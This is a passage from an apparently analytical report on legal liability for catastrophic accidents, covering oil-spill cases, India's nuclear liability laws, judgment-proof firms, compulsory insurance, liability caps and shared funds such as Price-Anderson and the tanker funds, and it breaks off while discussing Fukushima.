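Channelling gives victims certainty about whom to sue, but they have reason to look for other defendants if the named party's cover is too small. The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its registered owner was a little-known Maltese company. The oil company Total had checked and approved the ship, and an Italian classification society, RINA, had certified its condition. (Classification societies inspect ships and set technical standards for them.)

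French prosecutors brought criminal charges against Total, RINA and the individuals behind the ship's owner and manager, and the victims joined the case to claim damages. In 2010, an appeal court upheld the convictions but decided that the 1992 convention protected Total from the damages claims, because Total was in effect a charterer and had not been reckless in the treaty's sense. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, disagreed in 2012. It held that Total's carelessness in checking the ship was reckless in that sense, and that the other defendants had lost their protection because they had been reckless too. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same conduct, which makes it hard for an insurer to predict who else might have to pay.

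Claimants could also get around the convention by suing under waste law. The French village of Mesquer sued Total companies this way for its clean-up costs. In 2008, the European Court of Justice decided that spilled oil could be waste under EU law. The producer of the oil might then have to pay costs that the shipowner and the international fund did not cover, if its conduct had contributed to the risk of a spill.

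After the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in November 2002, Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society that had certified the ship, for about $1 billion in New York. A judge dismissed the claim in 2008, reasoning that the convention protected the society as a party performing services for the ship and that Spain had to sue at home. An appeal court set this decision aside because the United States does not belong to the convention. Spain finally lost in 2012 because it had not produced enough evidence that the society had been reckless.

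In 2016, Spain's Supreme Court convicted the ship's captain of recklessly damaging the environment. He lost his protection under the convention but could not pay for the damage. The court also held the ship's insurer liable up to the $1 billion limit of its policy, far more than the convention required it to cover. The insurer argued that the policy required Spain to bring its claim to arbitration in London, and the two sides were still litigating this in the English courts in 2024.

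Given these cases, legislators should specify whether reckless conduct removes a party's protection and, if so, define recklessness clearly. They should also specify whether the law protects inspectors and certifiers and whether it overrides other statutes. A treaty cannot stop courts in countries that have not joined it from hearing a claim.

A legislature may want to leave some of these routes open, because the prospect of paying gives oil companies a reason to check ships more carefully. Total, for example, could have refused to use a 24-year-old tanker. The nuclear treaties bar victims' claims even against a reckless supplier, which gives suppliers more certainty but less incentive to take care.

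### Supplier recourse in India

India tried to channel victims' claims to the operator while keeping suppliers financially responsible for defects. Its government had indemnified nuclear suppliers until 2010, according to *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, 2010* (2019), an analysis by the Indian think tank CSTEP. But many Indians thought that those responsible for the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant, which killed thousands of people, had not been punished enough. In June 2010, an Indian court sentenced seven former managers of the company's Indian subsidiary to only two years in prison, and the resulting anger influenced the nuclear bill then before parliament.

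*The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, 2010* directed liability to the operator, as its full title states, but two of its provisions worried suppliers. Section 17(b) gave an operator that had compensated victims a right of recourse against a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services caused the accident, even if the defect was hidden. Section 46 stated that the Act applied in addition to other laws. Frontline's *Provisions of the Act* (2015) reproduces both sections.

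The second provision, section 46, was potentially more expensive for suppliers. An operator could recover no more from a supplier than it had paid to victims, and the Act capped that amount. If section 46 allowed victims to sue suppliers directly under ordinary tort law, the cap would not apply. The Indian government argued in 2015 that the section did not allow such suits, but its interpretation does not bind the courts.

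American and French reactor companies objected to the recourse provision while parliament was considering the bill (The Indian Express, *Why SHANTI Act's nuclear liability limits are under Supreme Court scrutiny*). India had expected a large expansion of nuclear power after exporting countries lifted restrictions on nuclear trade with it in 2008. Kumar (2026), in *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?*, counts at least six foreign projects announced in the first wave of agreements, including a French plan for six reactors at Jaitapur. By the time parliament replaced the Act in 2025, no American or French company had begun building a reactor under it.

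The Act may be only partly to blame. Residents protested against some of the projects, the electricity would have been expensive, and the French supplier Areva and the American supplier Westinghouse both ran into serious financial trouble. Russia's state-owned nuclear company continued to build reactors at Kudankulam in southern India despite the Act. India's experience is good evidence that private suppliers object to open-ended recourse, but it cannot show how many reactors the provision prevented.

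In December 2025, India enacted the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which repeals the 2010 Act and removes the operator's right of recourse for defective equipment. Under section 16, the operator can recover from others only if a written contract provides for it, or from an individual who intended to cause nuclear damage. These are essentially the two exceptions in the Paris and Vienna conventions. The operator therefore has no recourse against the supplier of a faulty pump unless the supplier agreed to it in a written contract.

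Section 81 bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Act assigns to its own claims bodies. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers*, a critical article on the bill, concludes that this closes the route to ordinary tort claims that section 46 had left open. The operator remains liable, and the government is responsible for losses above the operator's limit. Section 11 does not mention fault, but the government's August 2026 draft rules make the operator's liability explicitly strict, according to The Tribune's *Draft SHANTI Rules set operator liability, financial safeguards for private nuclear push* (2026).

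The Act's channelling rules may not last. Petitioners have asked India's Supreme Court to strike down parts of the Act, arguing that limited liability for operators and none for suppliers will encourage both to take less care. At a hearing in May, the Chief Justice asked who would bring the necessary technology to India if the law did not limit liability, according to ETV Bharat's *'Highly Sensitive Legislative Policy Matter'* (2026). In August, the court asked the government whether the Act would prevent judges from awarding fair compensation, as The Indian Express reported in *Are courts precluded from granting fair compensation for nuclear mishaps*. If the court decides that judges can still do so, victims may be able to recover more than the Act provides.

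The effect of dropping supplier recourse will be hard to measure because the SHANTI Act also lets private companies own and operate nuclear plants for the first time. *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*, from World Nuclear News, describes the ban on private control and the 2010 liability rules as separate barriers to investment. If foreign suppliers now sign contracts, either change could be the reason. They may also stay away for other reasons, since *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that renewable energy with storage is usually cheaper than new nuclear power.

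### Choosing the party to name

The best party to hold liable is one that can reduce the risk. A reactor operator trains its staff, maintains the equipment and can shut the reactor down. It can also influence suppliers through its contracts. The registered owner of a tanker may have much less control, because a separate company often manages the ship and an oil company decides whether to trust the ship with a cargo.

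The responsible party also needs information about the risk. An operator knows its own plant well, but a reactor's designer may hear about faults at every plant that uses the design. Even if the law protects the designer from claims, it can still require the designer to report those faults to operators and regulators.

Insurers must be willing to cover the named party. They can inspect a licensed plant or a registered ship and estimate what an accident there would cost. That estimate is harder to make for a pump manufacturer, which may not know which plants use its pumps. A company that owns a single tanker could not pay for a major spill out of its own assets, so naming it makes sense only because the convention also requires it to carry insurance.

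Victims should be able to identify the responsible party without an investigation. A farmer can look up the holder of a reactor's licence, and a fishing village can look up a ship's registered owner. Canada could easily identify the launching state because it knew where the satellite came from, but a scrap of metal from an old rocket may be much harder to trace.

These criteria often point to different parties. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, includes channelling among the principles that might be useful for AI harm across borders. With AI, too, the party with the most control may not be the easiest to find. When the criteria conflict, it usually makes sense to name a party that victims can identify and insurers will cover, since compensation depends on both. The law then has to give the other parties a reason to take care, through recourse, penalties or safety rules.

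A legislature could, for instance, allow recourse for hidden defects up to a fixed sum that suppliers can insure. But a low limit may do little to improve safety. With a limit of $100 million, the tests would save the pump manufacturer only $100,000 in expected payments but cost $1 million, so a regulator would still have to require them.

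## Making sure the responsible party can pay

A law can hold the right party liable and still leave victims unpaid if that party has too little money. Such a party also has less reason to take care, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets runs a plant with a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. The precaution would save society an expected $100 million a year. It would save the company an expected $2 million a year, because the company can lose no more than its $2 billion. If the precaution costs $20 million a year, the company will not take it.

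The gap also affects whether the company builds the plant at all, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the plant would earn $50 million a year, the company builds it because it expects to pay only $4 million in damages. The expected harm is $200 million a year, so society has a net loss of $150 million a year.

Negligence made the chlorine company more careful than strict liability did, but at this scale the advantage is small. Under negligence, the company compares the cost of the precaution with an expected loss of $4 million (a 0.2% chance of losing $2 billion). It would pay for a $3 million precaution that it would skip under strict liability, but still not for a $20 million one.

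In theory, a company with few assets could even spend too much on safety. After an accident, victims would take any money the company had not spent on safety, so safety costs its owners slightly less than the full price. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that this matters little when accidents are unlikely. A 0.2% chance of an accident lowers the owners' cost of safety by only 0.2%.

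The company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Fairly priced full cover would cost $200 million a year, and $196 million of that would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, owners who care only about average returns buy no cover, while owners who dislike risk may still insure fully if their assets are worth nearly as much as the harm they could cause.

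The problem also arises well below $100 billion. In 1965 the city of Midland, Texas, bought 20,000 acres of ranch land as a reserve water supply, and in 2003 the water samples were salty. Inside Climate News reports that the city's investigation soon pointed to Heritage Standard, a small oil company with wells nearby. Kelli Norfleet, a lawyer who was not involved in the case, explained in Haynes Boone's *Norfleet in Inside Climate News* (2026) that a bankrupt company often has little money left by the time anyone considers environmental costs.

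### Keeping the danger away from the money

A company can become judgment-proof deliberately as well as by bad luck. A large manufacturer might hand its most dangerous process to a small supplier, so that victims can claim only against the supplier's assets. This works especially well for diseases that take decades to appear. A worker who inhales a carcinogen in 1970 may fall ill in 1995, and by then the supplier's owners may have taken out the profits and closed the company.

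Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of liability avoidance in the number of small firms that entered different US industries between 1967 and 1980. They used workers' exposure to carcinogens to identify the industries where future claims could be large. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and attributed an increase of roughly 20% in the number of small corporations to the wish to avoid liability.

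That figure is less certain than the general point. A count of new firms does not show which of them took over dangerous work from a larger company. The federal government also began regulating workplace safety in the early 1970s, and if inspectors paid less attention to small firms, dangerous work could have moved to those firms for that reason. Later research on chemical spills gives only partial support, because Alberini and Austin did not find that small firms had necessarily become more numerous.

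Borrowing can have a similar effect. If the company with $2 billion in assets borrows $1.5 billion against them and pays the cash to its shareholders, it has only $500 million of its own left to lose. In bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets normally collect before accident victims. A legislature could reverse that order, but lenders would then charge more to any company that might cause a large accident.

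### Minimum assets and guarantees

The most direct remedy is to bar a company from a dangerous activity unless it owns enough to pay for an accident. Shavell objects that this excludes too many companies. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected harm is about $100,000. A $2 million minimum for assets would exclude an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000. If the possible loss were $100 billion, only a few of the world's largest companies would qualify. An owner could also meet the requirement when applying for a licence and pay out the money later, so officials would have to keep checking.

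With a guarantee, a bank or a specialist company called a surety promises to pay up to a fixed amount if the operator does not. The operator pays a yearly fee and needs less money of its own. The surety has a reason to find out whether the operator is likely to fail to pay.

Texas provides the best evidence that requiring companies to buy cover can work. A 2001 law required oil and gas companies to buy cover, usually a surety bond, for damage they might be unable to pay for. According to the American Economic Association, premiums depended on a driller's ability to pay environmental costs and on its safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare how companies responded. Small companies improved their environmental performance substantially and produced less. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production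 that small companies gave up. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that it may have cost society more than it was worth.

But the Texas bonds were often too small to pay for the damage. Their value depended on the number of wells, and a company with 100 or more wells had to provide only $250,000. For a company with 500 wells, that was $500 a well, while plugging an abandoned well commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars. During the pandemic, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, and many wells were abandoned.

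These two findings are compatible, because even a small bond can drive out the worst operators if sureties charge them heavily or turn them away. Covering the damage takes a much larger bond, so a legislature that wants both has to base the amount on the likely cost of the harm.

### Liability of parents and lenders

If the company with $2 billion belongs to a parent with another $78 billion, a law could make the parent pay as well. The group would then have $80 billion to lose, so the precaution would be worth $80 million a year to it, and it would pay the $20 million for it. Shavell notes that this works only to the extent that the parent has assets of its own and can control the injurer's actions.

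Courts are usually reluctant to go this far, because shareholders' limited liability is a basic rule of company law. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent was not liable under the Superfund law merely because it owned and controlled the polluting subsidiary. Claimants had to show that the subsidiary was a sham or that the parent had itself run the polluting plant. A stricter rule would make more parents liable, but it would give them a reason to sell dangerous subsidiaries or to buy from independent firms instead, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone.

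The law can also hold lenders liable, since they can monitor a borrower and refuse it money. But a lender that might have to pay for an accident will charge more interest. Suppose a small firm would be worth $10 million to its owners without an accident and nothing after one. If the extra interest reduces the $10 million to $8 million, the owners have less to lose from an accident and less reason to prevent it. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) concluded that making lenders fully liable can therefore increase the number of accidents.

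In 1990, a US federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable under Superfund if it was able to influence how its borrower handled hazardous waste. Banks warned that they would stop lending to small businesses that used chemicals. This worried Congress, which in 1996 protected lenders that did not take part in running the borrower's business.

### When compulsory insurance helps

Insurance can restore the missing incentive by turning a large loss the company may never pay into a premium it has to pay every year. If the company must buy full cover, a fair premium is $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The $20 million precaution saves the company $100 million in premiums, so the company buys it. The premium also makes the plant unprofitable, as it should, because the plant's expected harm exceeds its earnings even with the precaution.

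This result holds only if the insurer can observe the precaution. If it cannot, it charges the same premium either way, so the company saves nothing by taking care. The company then has less incentive to be careful than it did without insurance, when it had at least a $2 million reason. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard.

Insurers can easily check whether a plant has fitted a valve, but find it harder to judge how well the staff follow instructions. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. The company might decide against extra inspections or better staff training if these would not affect its premium. Without the insurance, it would have had $200 million at stake and might have paid for both. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again finds that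 compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Compulsory insurance can also exclude companies with few assets from worthwhile activities.

The amount of cover matters as much as the quality of the monitoring. Suppose the law requires only $10 billion of insurance, and the insurer can observe the precaution. Taking the precaution lowers the premium by $10 million and the expected loss of the company's own $2 billion by another $2 million. The company gains $12 million, less than the $20 million the precaution costs. It would need at least $18 billion of cover for the precaution to pay for itself, far more than insurers have been willing to provide for a single nuclear plant. Nuclear law therefore adds industry pools and state backstops.

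Insurers may also stop offering cover. When Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, a few American insurers sold pollution policies. By 1983 at least a dozen did, and more than 40 had joined a pool to share the risks. According to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, London reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) then withdrew. By the end of 1984 only about eight pollution insurers remained in the world, and two of them covered dangerous sites such as chemical plants. If a government makes insurance compulsory, insurers can stop the activity by refusing to cover it, so the government has to decide in advance what happens if they refuse.

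### Insurers as private regulators

The idea that insurance could prevent accidents would once have seemed odd. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that it would make people careless. In *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, Abraham describes American tort law as ambivalent about liability insurance, although it values insurance because an insured defendant is more likely to pay the victim in full.

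Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers could do better than government at encouraging safe behaviour, because an insurer loses money when its customers have accidents and sees claims from many similar businesses. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they describe pollution insurers that send engineers to examine how a landfill is built, and product insurers that review designs and warnings. Insurers can also pay for safety measures that benefit people other than the buyer. A hidden tracking device in one car deters thieves from stealing others, because they cannot tell which cars have it. Drivers have too little reason to buy one for their neighbours' sake, so car insurers have often offered discounts of about 20% to those who do.

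Their strongest evidence comes from workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without proof of fault. Insurers raise an employer's premium after a bad year and lower it after a good one, and some studies found that this improved safety, especially at larger firms. But workplace injuries are common enough for an insurer to tell a safe factory from a dangerous one by its claims. A company that might cause one catastrophe in a thousand years will almost certainly have a clean record, even if it is careless.

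Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, object that most of what insurers do only limits the moral hazard that insurance creates. A deductible (the part of each loss that the customer must pay) makes a factory owner more careful than they would be with full cover, but no more careful than they would be without insurance. Trout reviews sceptics' examples of insurers underpricing risks to win customers, failing to cooperate on safety, or helping customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

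A competing insurer has little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can use, and it may lose customers if it demands too much of them. Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that these obstacles largely disappear when cover is compulsory and a single group of insurers provides it. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on liability cover for US nuclear plants, sends specialist engineers to inspect them and shares its recommendations with its customers. The utilities also own an insurer that covers some of the risks and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. The institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by sharing its ignored warnings with the board and the government regulator.

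That example shows that private inspectors can have real power, but not how much safer insurance made the plants. A strict government regulator also oversaw them, and part of the institute's power came from its ability to involve that regulator. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the question, though he reports that the company did not fund his 2025 article.

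The dispute is partly about how careful companies would be without insurance. A rich company has good reason to prevent a loss it could pay for, so an insurer has to be very effective at reducing risk to make up for the moral hazard. If a company expects to avoid paying for most of the damage it causes, it has little reason to take care, and even a mediocre insurer may improve safety. Boomhower's results fit this second case, because the small Texas drillers had previously been able to use bankruptcy to avoid paying for their damage. The argument applies only to accidents, because insurers do not normally cover harm that a customer causes on purpose.

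### Why legislatures cap liability

Insurers will not sell unlimited cover, and investors dislike a risk that could bankrupt them. A legislature that wants a dangerous industry to develop may therefore cap companies' liability. It may also offer the cap in return for the industry accepting strict liability and compulsory insurance.

A liability cap below a company's assets gives it less reason to take care, as in the example of the pump tests. A $30 billion cap on the company with $2 billion would change nothing by itself, because the company would run out of money long before reaching it. If the company also had to carry insurance up to the cap, and the premium reflected the precaution, the precaution would be worth $30 million a year. The company would then buy it for $20 million, which it would not do with unlimited liability and no insurance.

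Trout's 2024 proposal would set the liability cap well above what companies could pay and require them to carry insurance. He also suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would reduce risky activity without making companies more careful. He offers no measurements to support that claim, so a regulator could not safely rely on it when choosing a cap.

Any cap that leaves losses unpaid also acts as a subsidy. Economists have tried to value the subsidy under the Price-Anderson Act by estimating what nuclear operators would pay to insure losses above the legal limit. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, extrapolated from the premiums insurers charged for the first layer of cover and put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 version of the Act. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error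 in the calculation and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), estimated about $600,000.

For 100 reactors, these figures imply a subsidy of $2.2 billion, $230 million or $60 million a year. Inflation cannot explain the difference, since the most recent estimate is the lowest. The subsidy is hard to estimate mainly because very large accidents have been too rare for anyone to know how likely they are. If an accident would cost $100 billion more than the cap, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 implies a subsidy of $10 million a year per reactor, and a chance of 1 in a million implies $100,000. Part of the subsidy would remain even if Congress repealed the cap, because an operator could still go bankrupt before paying all the damages.

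### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed eleven workers and released oil for 87 days. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million. By 2018, BP put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion.

Much of the difference arose because the cap applied only to damages under the Act, such as fishermen's lost income and harm to wildlife. It did not limit cleanup costs or fines. BP agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the federal criminal case and a further $5.5 billion in civil penalties under the Clean Water Act.

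BP also gave up the cap on damages. It promised to pay all legitimate claims, agreed with the White House in June 2010 to set aside $20 billion, and told a court that October that it would not rely on the cap. The cap probably offered BP little protection by then, because the Act removed it if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules had caused the spill. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP also wanted to keep drilling in American waters, and a long fight to avoid paying fishermen would have made that harder.

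Perhaps most importantly, BP could afford to pay. It was one of the largest companies in the world and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets to raise the money. The Act did not require offshore operators to show that they could pay more than $150 million. The government has since raised the cap on damages for inflation, to $134 million in 2014, but that is still tiny compared with what BP paid. If a small company had drilled the well, the victims would soon have had to turn to the federal oil spill fund, which at the time could pay at most $1 billion per spill.

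## Building a shared fund for losses no single party can cover

The federal fund behind the Deepwater Horizon claims got most of its money from a tax on oil, so the whole industry would have helped to pay if BP had gone bankrupt. Such a fund is a form of risk pool, which can pay a larger claim than any one of its members could. Whether it can cover its members' losses depends on whether those losses happen separately or together.

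### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose each of 100 companies has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and the accidents are independent. A company on its own pays nothing in most years, but a single accident could ruin it. Together, the companies average one accident a year, so sharing the losses equally costs each company an average of $1 million a year. If each sets aside $3 million a year, the pool can cover three accidents, which is enough to pay every claim in about 98 years out of 100.

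Statisticians measure this kind of unpredictability by the standard deviation, σ, which is about $10 million a year for one of these companies. For each member's share in a pool of *n* companies, it is

*σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two companies' losses. If the losses are unrelated, *ρ* is 0, and a pool of 100 cuts the standard deviation to $1 million. A pool of 10,000 cuts it to $100,000. If *ρ* is only 0.1, a pool of 100 still has a standard deviation of $3.3 million per member, and no number of extra members can bring it below about $3.1 million.

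If *ρ* is 1, pooling achieves nothing. Suppose all 100 companies use the same component, and a hidden flaw in it would make every plant fail in the same year. The pool would owe $10 billion, and the companies' contributions of $3 million each would together cover 3% of it.

Nuclear accidents are too rare to be predictable, even when many reactors are pooled. If 95 reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident per year, the pool would average about one every thousand years. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the US nuclear regulator, explains that insurers have too few past losses to calculate a premium and have to rely on judgement. It concludes that the only practical method is to insure the whole industry over a long period.

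Pooling still helps with such rare losses because it divides them. A $10 billion bill would bankrupt many companies, but splitting it into 95 bills of about $105 million might bankrupt none. This works only if the other members can pay when the bill arrives. If a severe accident leads the government to shut every similar reactor, those members will lose their income just when they have to pay.

### Who pays, when and how much

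The companies that create a risk are the obvious contributors, but a law can also require their customers or suppliers to contribute. A wide pool raises more money while keeping each contributor's share small. But it includes people who can do little to prevent an accident, and they may object to paying for other people's mistakes.

If companies contribute before an accident, victims can draw on an existing fund, and a company that later goes bankrupt has at least paid its share up to then. But the legislature has to guess how much to collect, and the money may sit unused for decades. Collecting contributions after an accident, as retrospective premiums, avoids both problems, but victims then depend on the companies still being in business and on the government making them pay.

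A flat rate is easy to administer but weakens each member's incentive to be careful. Suppose ten companies share their losses equally, and one could spend $2 million a year on a precaution that halves its 1% annual chance of a $1 billion accident. The precaution would save the pool an average of $5 million a year, but the company's share of that saving would be only $500,000. The company will not take the precaution unless the pool lowers its contribution in return or the other nine companies, which would save $4.5 million a year between them, can require it to.

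A loss may exceed the pool, however large the pool is. The law can then leave victims without compensation for the rest, make the liable company pay it, or have the state pay it. A legislature that does not choose in advance will have to choose after the accident, when victims need money and the liable company may be close to collapse.

### Price-Anderson's layers

The Price-Anderson Act provides two layers of money for accidents at large American reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, gives the amounts as of July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In the first layer, owners must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, whether it has one reactor or several.

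A pool of insurers provides this cover through American Nuclear Insurers. When insurers formed a nuclear pool in 1956, they offered $60 million, although no other American industry had been able to obtain more than $15 million. By 2019 the pool had 23 members. Each pays a fixed share of every loss and does not have to cover another member's share if that member defaults. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the members kept 66% of the risk and passed the rest to a utility-owned insurer and to reinsurers around the world.

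Premiums for the first layer partly reflect risk, because they depend on a reactor's type, size, location and operating record. The NRC puts the 2025 average for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million. The insurers set aside about three-quarters of the premium for claims, hold it for ten years and then refund part of it if the industry's claims have been low. In 2018 they returned $53 million, or 92% of what they had reserved in 2008. Because the refund depends on the whole industry's claims, each owner gains a little when others avoid accidents.

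The second layer is a retrospective premium, which nobody owes until the damage exceeds $500 million. The Congressional Research Service, in a briefing from February 2025, puts the maximum at $158.0 million per reactor. The pool covers 95 reactors, one of which has closed but still takes part. The total for one accident is therefore

95 × $158.0 million + $500 million = about $15.5 billion.

If that is not enough, the government can add a 5% surcharge to the retrospective premiums. Each reactor's owner then owes up to $165.9 million, and the total rises to about $16.3 billion.

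Suppose an accident causes $8 billion of damage to the public. The damaged plant's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $7.5 billion, at about $79 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $790 million. The charge is the same for every reactor, including the damaged one, and well-run plants get no discount.

The Act limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the whole industry would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year. The $8 billion accident would take more than three years to pay for, and an accident that used up the second layer would take more than six. The limit protects the other owners from a sudden bill but could delay payments to victims.

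Defaults could leave a further gap. American Nuclear Insurers has agreed to advance up to $30 million after one accident for owners who do not pay, but that is less than a fifth of one reactor's full premium. If a company with ten reactors went bankrupt, up to $1.58 billion of the second layer might go unpaid.

The fund also shrinks whenever a reactor leaves the pool. There were 110 operating reactors in the United States in 1996 and 94 in 2020. New small reactors may not replace the lost contributions, because the second layer covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service explains that a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would not contribute, while one with six 120-megawatt reactors would pay as if it had only one.

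### From federal money to industry money

In 1957 the federal government promised $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million. In 1975 Congress created the retrospective premium, which reactor owners would pay after an accident, and reduced the federal share as the industry's share grew. The NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982. At $5 million per reactor, the premiums could then raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, this matched the original $560 million and effectively ended the federal indemnity for large reactors.

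If damage exceeds the total, Congress has committed to review the accident and provide "full and prompt compensation to the public", as quoted in *Senate Report 109-99*. But the Act does not specify where the money would come from, so victims would have to wait for Congress to vote for the money or find another source.

That could easily happen after a severe accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, a 2024 document supporting the Act, cites estimates from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion for the off-site cost of such an accident in the United States. The highest estimate is about three and a half times the two layers combined. More money might be available after an accident involving several reactors, since the Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for one that damaged three reactors at a single site.

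In March 2024, Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date mainly affects new reactors, because those already covered stay covered as long as they operate.

### Payments after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the largest test of the system so far. On 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living nearby to leave. At the time, insurers provided $140 million of cover.

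The insurers' representatives arrived the day after the accident and opened a claims office two days later. They advertised in local newspapers and paid evacuated families' living expenses without waiting for proof of fault. By 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people. Some families returned what they had not spent. According to the American Nuclear Society, the insurers paid about $1.2 million for 3,170 evacuation claims, an average of around $380, and a further $92,000 for 636 people's lost wages.

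Larger claims took longer to settle. In September 1981, the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. Other cases continued until 2003. The final cost was about $71 million, including roughly $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses such as legal fees. The system therefore paid for lodging very quickly, but was much slower and more expensive when claimants disputed how radiation had affected them.

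The total liability bill was about half of the first layer, and no accident since has reached the second, so nobody knows how promptly the owners of 95 reactors would pay or how many would go to court first. Liability insurance also didn't cover damage to the plant, which cost about $973 million to clean up. The NRC later required owners to carry separate insurance for on-site damage, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

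### The tanker funds

Under the international system for compensating oil pollution damage, both the companies that receive oil and the owners of the ships that carry it pay. The first layer of compensation comes from the shipowner's compulsory insurance under the 1992 liability convention. The second comes from the 1992 Fund, an intergovernmental body with about 120 member countries. Just over 30 of them also belong to the Supplementary Fund, which provides a third layer.

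The limits are set in special drawing rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund unit based on several currencies and worth roughly $1.40. The owner of a tanker of up to 5,000 tons must pay at most 4.51 million SDRs. The limit rises by 631 SDRs for each additional ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million. The 1992 Fund raises the total available for one spill, including the owner's payment, to 203 million SDRs, and the Supplementary Fund raises it to 750 million, or a little over $1 billion.

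Suppose a 50,000-ton tanker causes 500 million SDRs of damage in a country that belongs to both funds. The shipowner's insurer pays about 33 million SDRs, the 1992 Fund pays 170 million and the Supplementary Fund pays the remaining 297 million. If the country belongs only to the 1992 Fund, the victims share 203 million SDRs, about 41% of their losses.

The funds collect most of their money after a spill. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year in a member country must contribute in proportion to the amount it receives. If all contributors received 1.5 billion tonnes in total and one refinery received 10 million of that, it would pay about 1.1 million of the 170 million SDRs in this example.

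Small contributions from many refineries can pay for a spill that would ruin a shipowner, but they do little to make tankers safer, because a refinery pays the same per tonne whether it hires a modern ship or a rusting one. Since 2006, shipowners and their insurers have reduced the oil companies' share of the cost through voluntary agreements, including one to repay half of what the Supplementary Fund spends on a spill. That gives shipowners a larger stake in preventing accidents, but their insurance still spreads most of the cost among them.

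The *Erika* spill off Brittany shows how the layers worked for an ordinary claimant. The shipowner's insurer and the 1992 Fund ran a joint claims office in Lorient. Suppose a hotel owner lost €10,000 of bookings after oil reached the beach. She could take her accounts to that office and did not need to show that anyone had been careless, but experts for the insurer and the Fund would check that the spill had caused the loss.

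The shipowner's limit was only about €13 million, and the 1992 Fund brought the total to about €185 million under the lower limits that applied in 1999. The Fund did not know how much would be claimed in total, so in 2000 it paid only half of each approved claim. The hotel owner would have received €5,000. The Fund raised the proportion to 80% in 2001 and to 100% in 2003, when she would have received the rest.

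Full payment was possible partly because the French government and the oil company Total agreed to wait until other victims had been paid. About 7,000 people and organisations claimed €389 million. The insurer and the Fund paid about €130 million after rejecting some claims and reducing others. Fear that the money would run out led governments to raise the limits by about half from November 2003 and to set up the Supplementary Fund in 2005. In its first 20 years, the Supplementary Fund did not have to pay for any spill.

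### When the money ran out at Fukushima

Japan had no industry pool above the first layer of cover when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japanese law made Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) strictly liable without limit, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion for the plant (about $1.1 billion, according to Arceneaux and colleagues). Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government had to provide the ¥120 billion under a separate indemnity agreement.

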